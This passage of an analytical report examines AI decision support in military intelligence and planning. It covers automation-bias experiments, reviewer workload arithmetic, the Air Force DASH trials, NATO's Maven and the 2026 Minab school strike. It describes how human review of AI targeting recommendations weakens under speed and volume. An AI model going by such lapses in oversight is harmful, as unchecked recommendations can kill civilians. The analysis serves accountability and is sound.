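Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against a guide that showed the shape of each aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail.

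| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high as the simple ones, mainly because they cover only trials in which the AI was wrong, roughly half of the total. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted rates also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this accounts for very little of the gap. Without any adjustment, dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8%, and dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about one time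 in 12, and the public almost one time in five.

Both rates are much lower than the one in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026), which says that people in high-stakes settings accept 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. There is probably no single rate. People at West Point had a guide in front of them, and an analyst with no independent way to check the machine's advice might accept wrong advice more often.

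The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting it whenever they kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, this appears to include people who had been right from the start and agreed with the AI. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well before receiving advice, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were agreements. The public scored 52% in practice, so on the same assumption about 400 of their 718 rejections would be agreements and about 300 real refusals. On that rough estimate, the cadets were much more willing to accept a correction, although the published rates are almost identical. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

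Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how their adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Considering an adviser's testing is sensible in general, but it didn't help in this experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

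The comparison doesn't show that military education made the difference. All the cadets were surveyed in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread, and all the members of the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI and were more often men. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences, but no adjustment can separate the effect of training from the effect of the three years between the surveys.

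For machine sorting, the study's most important limitation is that it could not test errors of omission. Every participant saw every aircraft, so nobody had to notice one that the AI had failed to flag. When there was no advice, participants gave one answer and moved on. The results apply when software mislabels a barn as a missile launcher, but not when it fails to detect a field hospital.

### People and AI against the better of the two

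Automation bias and aversion both reduce what a person and a machine can achieve together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to measure the overall effect. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The losses were mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, such as classifying a picture. Tasks that required creating something, such as writing a text, showed signs of a gain, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the results. The combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

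A competent reviewer can make results worse. Suppose software judges 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and a reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes but overturns seven of its correct answers. Together they get 87 right, three fewer than the software alone. Reviewing helps only if people correct more answers than they spoil, and that gets harder as software improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to correct.

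In a study of a language model, doctors likewise made little use of answers that were better than their own. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written medical cases to 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, while those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

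A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), had a much better result. The trial divided more than 105,000 women into two groups. In one group, software gave each woman's X-rays a risk score, then one radiologist read the lower-risk X-rays and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read all the X-rays without AI. Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% less reading.

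The trial is strong evidence that a machine can sort well for people who then decide. It did not test the software alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. The software determined how much attention each X-ray received, but at least one person looked at every X-ray, so no cancer could go unseen because its X-ray fell below a cut-off. An intelligence agency that collects millions of pictures can't have a person look at each one.

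### Rare targets

Reviewers are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People who seldom found anything gave up each search sooner.

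Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test cases to radiologists' ordinary breast-screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. When they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

In the million-item example, 0.9% of the flagged items are relevant, close to the 1% in the tool experiment. If analysts also missed 30%, they would miss 27 of the 90 relevant items that the software had flagged. Another ten fell below the cut-off, so 37 of the 100 relevant items would be lost. The 30% rate comes from a different task, and analysts might do better with written reports or more time. Still, it suggests that lowering the cut-off gains less than the software's detection rate implies. A lower cut-off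 lets in more relevant items but makes them a smaller share of what people read, so reviewers will probably overlook more of them.

### Minutes per item

On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She also said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

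Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, wanted less emphasis on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. The witnesses gave expert opinions and did not present measurements of how reviewers behave.

There is limited experimental evidence that haste affects how people respond to machine advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the increase may have little to do with haste.

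Arithmetic makes the point more convincingly. The time available for each item is:

minutes per item = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ items

The table applies this to 20 reviewers, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell. The middle row uses the 10,089 flagged items from the million-item example. The last row triples that number because NGA expects its data to more than triple by 2032. A shift is eight hours, but meetings, breaks and writing might leave only five for reviewing.

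| Items a day | Time per item with eight hours of reviewing | Time per item with five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10,089 | 57 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 30,267 | 19 seconds | 12 seconds |

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, including opening the original picture, finding its date and looking for a second source. In five hours, 20 people can make 1,200 checks. That covers everything in the first row, 12% of the items in the second and 4% in the third. For the rest, they can only glance at the label and agree or disagree.

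Reviewers may be able to reject obvious mistakes at a glance and save their time for the difficult items, but only if they know which items are difficult. A wrong item with a high score and a clear label looks easy. An average also doesn't show how busy the busiest hour is. Rogers had nearly four minutes to deal with one aircraft, more than the lower two rows allow, but he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

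### Loss of skill

Reviewing also gives people less practice at the work they are supposed to check. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that people who only approve a machine's actions eventually lose the skill to supervise it. The Patriot crews are a partial example. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". But the briefing attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, so automation may not have been the main cause.

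Better measurements come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of these unassisted examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after. Using the software may have made the doctors worse at finding growths on their own, but the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

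Some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

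No comparable study has followed intelligence analysts before and after they began using AI. If their skills fade in the same way, analysts who mostly confirm labels would still recognise a bridging truck, but they would be more likely to lose the habit of working out what else the pictures should show if an attack were coming. That habit led the analyst in the river case to look for field hospitals.

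## From sorted intelligence to military plans

A planning staff builds on the analyst's findings but rarely sees the pictures and reports behind them. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a summary for officers, describes the fixed steps American staffs follow. They examine the mission, develop and compare several courses of action, select the best one and produce a plan or order. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official manual, *Joint Planning*, requires major commands to offer several feasible options. It also drops the separate terms for planning in a crisis and planning in advance, because both follow the same process.

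| Step | What the staff does | Where machine-sorted material enters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the situation | Describes the mission, the terrain, the weather and both sides' forces | Detections on the map, counts of vehicles, summaries of reports |
| Facts and assumptions | Lists what it knows and what it has to take as true for now | Statements that rest on what the software flagged or didn't flag |
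| Courses of action | Draws up several ways to carry out the mission | Ranked targets, routes and weapons, and sometimes whole plans |
| Analysis and comparison | Plays each option against the enemy's likely response, then scores them all on the same criteria | An enemy force taken from the estimate |
| The commander's choice | Presents the options for the commander to accept, change or reject | A short list with a summary of each option |

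The difference between a fact and an assumption matters for machine-sorted material. Small Wars Journal's primer for planners, *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, quotes the official definition of an assumption as something planners presume to be true "in the absence of facts". An assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. A careful staff keeps trying to confirm its assumptions and prepares in case one is wrong. Facts get less attention. The primer advises planners not to restate a fact that the commander and the planning group already know. This keeps briefings short, but it also means that nobody hears a mistaken fact again.

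### Nothing flagged at Site X

Suppose the government in the river case prepares an air strike on the pontoon bridges, in case the neighbouring army starts to cross. Site X is a wooded hill beside the shortest route to the river. A detector has searched twelve pictures of the hill for missile launchers and flagged none.

The analyst writes, "No air defences detected at Site X." An officer drafting the estimate shortens this to the more readable "No air defences at Site X", and the planning group copies that line into its list of facts. Nobody has lied, but the shortened line makes a claim about the site itself, when the analyst reported only the result of a search. By the official definition, that claim is an assumption, because the staff presumes it is true without having established it.

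The value of the search depends on the detection rate. Suppose analysts who know this army would have expected launchers on 30 of 100 such hills. A detector that finds 70% of launchers would miss nine of the 30. If there were no false alarms, those nine hills and the 70 empty ones would be unflagged, so an unflagged hill would have a 9 in 79 chance of hiding a launcher, or about 11%. If trees reduced the detection rate to 10%, the detector would miss 27 launchers, and the chance would be 27 in 97, or about 28%. That is close to the original 30%, so the staff would have learned almost nothing from the search, but the list of facts would be the same in both cases.

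The staff now draws up three courses of action: jets at dawn, helicopters at night, or armed drones. All three routes pass the hill because planners look for gaps in the enemy's defences, and Site X appears to be one. Route planning therefore steers aircraft towards places where the detector found nothing, including places where it missed defences.

Next, the staff compares the options on speed, fuel, expected losses and risk to civilians. A launcher on the hill would threaten all three options, so leaving it out doesn't affect which one looks best. Playing the options against an imaginary enemy doesn't reveal the omission either, because the officer who plays the enemy uses only the forces in the estimate, which has no launcher at Site X. The commander can question the staff, choose well among the three and still never test the claim they share, that Site X has no launcher. A fourth option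 that avoided the hill would test it, but that route is longer and burns more fuel. The staff would see no advantage in their figures, so they may drop it before the commander sees it.

A single launcher at Site X would spoil all three options because they all pass it. If they instead passed three different hills, each with an independent 11% chance of hiding a launcher, the chosen plan would still carry an 11% risk, but all three hills would have launchers only about 0.15% of the time. If a scout found a launcher on one hill, the commander could almost certainly switch to another plan.

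### Operations and forces

A mistake in an operational plan can come to light within hours. A reconnaissance flight may spot a launcher that the plan missed, or the launcher may fire at the first aircraft. Errors can last much longer when staffs plan what forces a country will need in five or fifteen years, including which aircraft and missiles to buy and how many crews to train.

Suppose the neighbouring army owns 60 launchers and the detector finds two-thirds of them. The defence ministry counts 40 and buys enough jamming equipment for 40. The next year's count is also about 40, which seems to confirm the first, but the same detector has made the same mistake. If the army then hid more launchers under trees, the count would fall, and the ministry might conclude that the threat was shrinking. It might learn the true number only in a war. However, years of planning leave time for other evidence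 to turn up, such as export records or a defector's report, which can help correct the error if somebody compares it with the count.

AI is also entering this kind of planning. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions in the committee versions of the 2026 American defence bill that direct the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI. It links these provisions to the design of current and future forces.

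### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing whether software can write the options itself. Its series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in April 2025. In each one, software developers and military operators spend two weeks in Las Vegas building small AI tools and trying them in simulated battles.

In a July 2025 Air Force test, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took on the task of finding the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while operators produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. For instance, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting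 for cloud over the target. Claude expected people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

By those times, the software was 120 times as fast as the operators. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said the machines were only sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many solutions. Neither officer explained how the Air Force had calculated these figures. The figures may cover different tools, or one may include the time people took to choose.

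Ohlund added that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An operator who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to read the 300 for a single problem. Operators therefore have to rely on the software's ranking, which becomes another cut-off. The software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. At 70%, about 90 recommendations in a list of 300 would be invalid.

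The September 2025 experiment, DASH 3, was closer to a planning staff's work. American, Canadian and British operators tested tools from seven teams on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software took under a minute to produce courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people wrote.

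That comparison sets the best of seven tools against the operators as a group, and the Air Force didn't publish the other tools' shares. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives more reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot parts of them, while the best software retained everything. But the company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

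The 48% therefore reflects people working under stress on unfamiliar problems, and a trained staff on familiar ground would probably do better. But wars also produce unfamiliar problems, and a gap of 49 percentage points is large. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces could carry out.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that the first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the operators, said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's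 practice, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data, and neither article gives the share of options that were workable.

### What the Air Force didn't measure

In DASH 3, people and software worked from the same briefing pack, so the experiment tested how well they reasoned from that information, not whether it was right. If the pack had wrongly listed Site X as undefended, a route past the hill would presumably have counted as valid. A real staff gets its information from sensors, detectors and summaries, each with its own errors. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

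The published results also don't show how well the plans would have worked against an enemy who reacted to them, for example by moving a launcher or leaving a decoy. The Air Force may be moving towards such a test. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment in which a Space Force officer led a crew and the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, and on problems with no perfect answer. The article gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

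Another gap is that the 97% figure measures the software's proposals, not the plans operators chose after reading them. Operators might discard the few bad options or might pick one, especially given automation bias.

### Planning software in service

Armed forces are already adopting such tools. In April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), NATO's operational headquarters committed to using the Maven Smart System within 30 days. By March 2026, NATO was installing it in all its operational headquarters, an admiral told Janes, a defence publisher.

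Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, meaning that it met the headquarters' requirements. Some accounts date this to August, when the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) appeared. NATO's security board separately cleared Maven to run on the alliance's classified network. Neither decision shows whether staffs plan better with it.

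The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises for NATO headquarters, also used Maven in its 2026 Steadfast Deterrence exercise to automate the opposing forces' responses. This could save a lot of work, and the software might suggest moves that a tired officer would miss. But if it bases the enemy's forces on the same estimate the planners use, the simulated enemy won't have a launcher at Site X either.

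The Pentagon's Thunderforge project is meant for larger plans, including the development of whole campaigns and the allocation of resources across a region (Defense One, 2025). In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the project. Scale's partners are Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, and the first users are the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit says AI agents will simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action" (quoted in Lovelace, 2025), so the same system would both improve the options and help to test them. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) says that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of the 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, which would be the first time the exercise included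 such tools.

The main American policy is a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Defense Department. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls it the Pentagon's third strategy for accelerating AI in four years. The memo sets up seven leading projects, three of which directly concern planning. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Open Arsenal is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That might be possible for a software update to a jammer, but hardly for a new aircraft. It would also leave much less time for a second source to correct a wrong count.

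The memo says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It orders officials to report every month on how quickly the projects deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. The newest commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of their public release. The Air Force published its DASH 3 results more than three months after the experiment, so under the 30-day schedule users could be working with a different model by the time they read how well the old one had done. The memo also lists testing and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" should be removed, but it does not specify whether officials should speed up the tests or cut them back.

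### More options and less time to object

The best argument for planning software is that people overlook options too. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the July 2025 experiment, told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, he thought first of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Ohlund argues that a wide range of machine-generated options also lets commanders keep alternatives open as a battle develops.

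Faster revision may be even more valuable. If a scout finds a launcher at Site X an hour before take-off, a staff that needs 19 minutes for each new course of action will have time for about three, while software can produce dozens. The DASH results support the claim about speed. The staff could also ask for a second set of plans that treats the hill as defended and see what it would give up by taking the safer route, but someone has to think of asking for it.

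A machine's options can also narrow what people consider through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A machine's plan contains far more useful information than a wheel, so staying close to it is often sensible, but people may improve the details without reconsidering the basis. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An operator can correct the timing or the fuel in such a plan, but those changes won't fix a weakness in the route past Site X.

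In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, makes an argument about strategy much like Pfaff's argument about analysis. In the Site X example, the software supplies both the mistaken fact and the plans that depend on it.

How much room faster planning leaves for dissent depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. If software writes the options in one minute instead of 19, the staff could spend the other 18 minutes arguing about them. Sochia's team in the MASH experiment used the saved time for more tasks. Five or six tasks in 50 to 60 minutes leaves roughly 8 to 12 minutes for each, including any time for objections.

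The Pentagon's incentives favour volume. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". He was talking about obstacles to adopting AI, not about staff officers who question a plan. But in an organisation that measures speed, an officer who suspects that the detector can't see through the trees at Site X has to slow the planning down to say so.

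## What happened in real operations: Minab, Barisha and Somalia

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, still used. It had become a school about ten years earlier, but an American target list included it as a military site. In the invented case of Site X, planners made the opposite error and overlooked a launcher.

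The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. Several steps in that account depend on a single news organisation's sources.

Sources also disagree about the number of deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156. Iranian state media gave higher figures. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cited them in March for a toll of at least 175. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited them for 182 deaths, 168 of them children. A UN communication that month mentioned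 information that at least 168 people had died, so the same number appears both as a total and as a count of children, and somebody may have copied it under the wrong heading. The UN mission's later count is more detailed and almost matches the prosecutor's.

### How an old label reached the strike list

Anyone with a recent satellite picture could have seen that the school building was no longer part of the base. According to The Washington Post's analysis, a wall separated the two from 2015, the building had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also maintained a website or other online presence for years.

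The official target database still listed the building as military. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps this database, which holds thousands of possible targets, and each entry is assigned to an agency that must keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command (CENTCOM) was probably responsible for this entry. Another of the newspaper's sources said the building was listed as a factory, but most accounts say it was listed as part of the naval base.

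An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

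Staff reviewed the building several times after the military first classified it, but nobody changed the entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so their age alone can't explain the mistake. Reviewers may have glanced at the site without comparing it with earlier pictures, or trusted the label more than what they saw.

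The DIA then passed the label to CENTCOM. Officers there reportedly produced coordinates from it without checking whether it was current, according to Just Security. American doctrine tells targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept an inherited label. A military lawyer also has to confirm that a target is lawful, but a lawyer who works from the same label will repeat the mistake. So several people can approve a target without anyone checking it independently.

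CNN's sources said critical databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Common Dreams' summary of an earlier CNN report, senior officials received messages that the data "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

The interface therefore showed, at least partly, how old the information was. But the published accounts describe general warnings about the target data and don't mention one about the school. If the same notice applied to hundreds of entries, commanders could infer that some were wrong but not which ones. They would have had to recheck them all or strike fewer targets.

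Maven then included the site among its recommendations for the first day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by EconoTimes. A person still had to approve it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that a three-star commander usually gives this approval after a legal review. An optional step called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Public accounts don't establish whether CENTCOM carried it out or who approved the school as a target.

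Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake at this point. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no such specialist assessed the site before the strike.

The flow of information also broke down after the strike. American staffs assess a strike in three stages, and the first two, which establish whether it hit and damaged the intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders who were still striking Iran could have used that material to avoid similar mistakes. But a US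 official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time.

### Aiming at the building

According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building intentionally, and had not hit it by accident while attacking the neighbouring base. That fits the account of a wrong label, because officers can deliberately target a building without knowing that it is a school.

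The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. It wrote in its report that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission had asked American officials for information and received no reply.

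Based on the military's preliminary inquiry, Just Security reached a milder conclusion about criminal guilt. It argued that a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake based on an old database entry would fall well short of that. But it also argued that the failure to check was itself a breach of the law of war, and that an officer who neglected a duty to check could face a court-martial. The law requires only feasible checks, and checking was clearly feasible for a fixed building that anyone could see in commercial pictures.

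### Human error, old data or AI

In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime", as Klare recounts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a list that planners had compiled over decades. People normally also review such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. At the time, the military used AI mostly on unknown or moving targets, not on fixed sites already on file.

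Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new pictures or found the school with an internet search. The military had software for comparing pictures, but reviewers normally used it only after noticing something odd. A reviewer who saw nothing wrong at Minab would have had no reason to use it.

Other accounts from the spring described a larger role for the software. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the officials, because if Maven drew its recommendations from the existing database, the school was on both the old list made by people and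 the new one generated by the software.

In September, people involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had combined to cause the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the administration, recounts that some CENTCOM personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations and that some had reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The headline overstates AI's role compared with the article, which also blames the database and the staff cuts.

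Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of this and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This is compatible with what the reviewers said about CENTCOM staff. If the software wasn't designed to check the age of its data, it could have worked as intended while officers assumed that it had made the check. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the check was missing but doesn't settle who should have dealt with that before the strike.

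The later account deserves somewhat more weight than the early denials because its sources had taken part in the review. But they were also unnamed, and both groups may have had something to protect. An official who had promoted Maven would prefer to blame old files, and one responsible for the files would prefer to blame overconfidence in Maven. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary, but his remark doesn't help decide between these accounts, since in all of them a person approved the target.

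Only the investigation's findings could resolve much of this. Lawmakers say that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial version in April. In July, an official told CNN that the report had since been delayed because the failures went back years and required further inquiries. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

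### What speed and volume changed

Most of the failures at Minab could have happened without AI. People left the entry unchanged for a decade, an analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool, and officers accepted an inherited label. In 1999, long before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on what Just Security describes as an outdated map. Commanders could also have bypassed the warnings about old data if they had planned the campaign entirely by hand.

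AI may have made those failures more dangerous by increasing the number of targets and reducing the time for each. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan. The Washington Post reported 5,500 by 11 March, and Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, about a third of the first day's total.

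Personnel reportedly used Maven to do work on target lists in minutes that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number that American forces struck. But the two figures may not cover the same sites, so they don't show how many suggestions people rejected, which would be better evidence of the quality of review than Cooper's promise.

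A simple formula separates the effect of the old database from the effect of the software:

expected wrongful strikes = targets struck × share of entries that are wrong × share of wrong entries that reviewers miss

Suppose 1% of the entries in the database are wrong. In a slow campaign, the military strikes 200 targets on the first day and reviewers miss 20% of the wrong entries, so it should expect 0.4 wrongful strikes. In a fast campaign with 1,000 targets, hurried reviewers miss 60%, and the expected number is six. With the same error rate in the database, the fast campaign should expect 15 times as many wrongful strikes, because it strikes five times as many targets and reviewers miss three times as large a share of the wrong entries.

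These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real shares. The example shows only how software could contribute to mistakes without adding any false labels. Software could also reduce mistakes if it compared each entry with new pictures and lowered the share of errors that reviewers miss.

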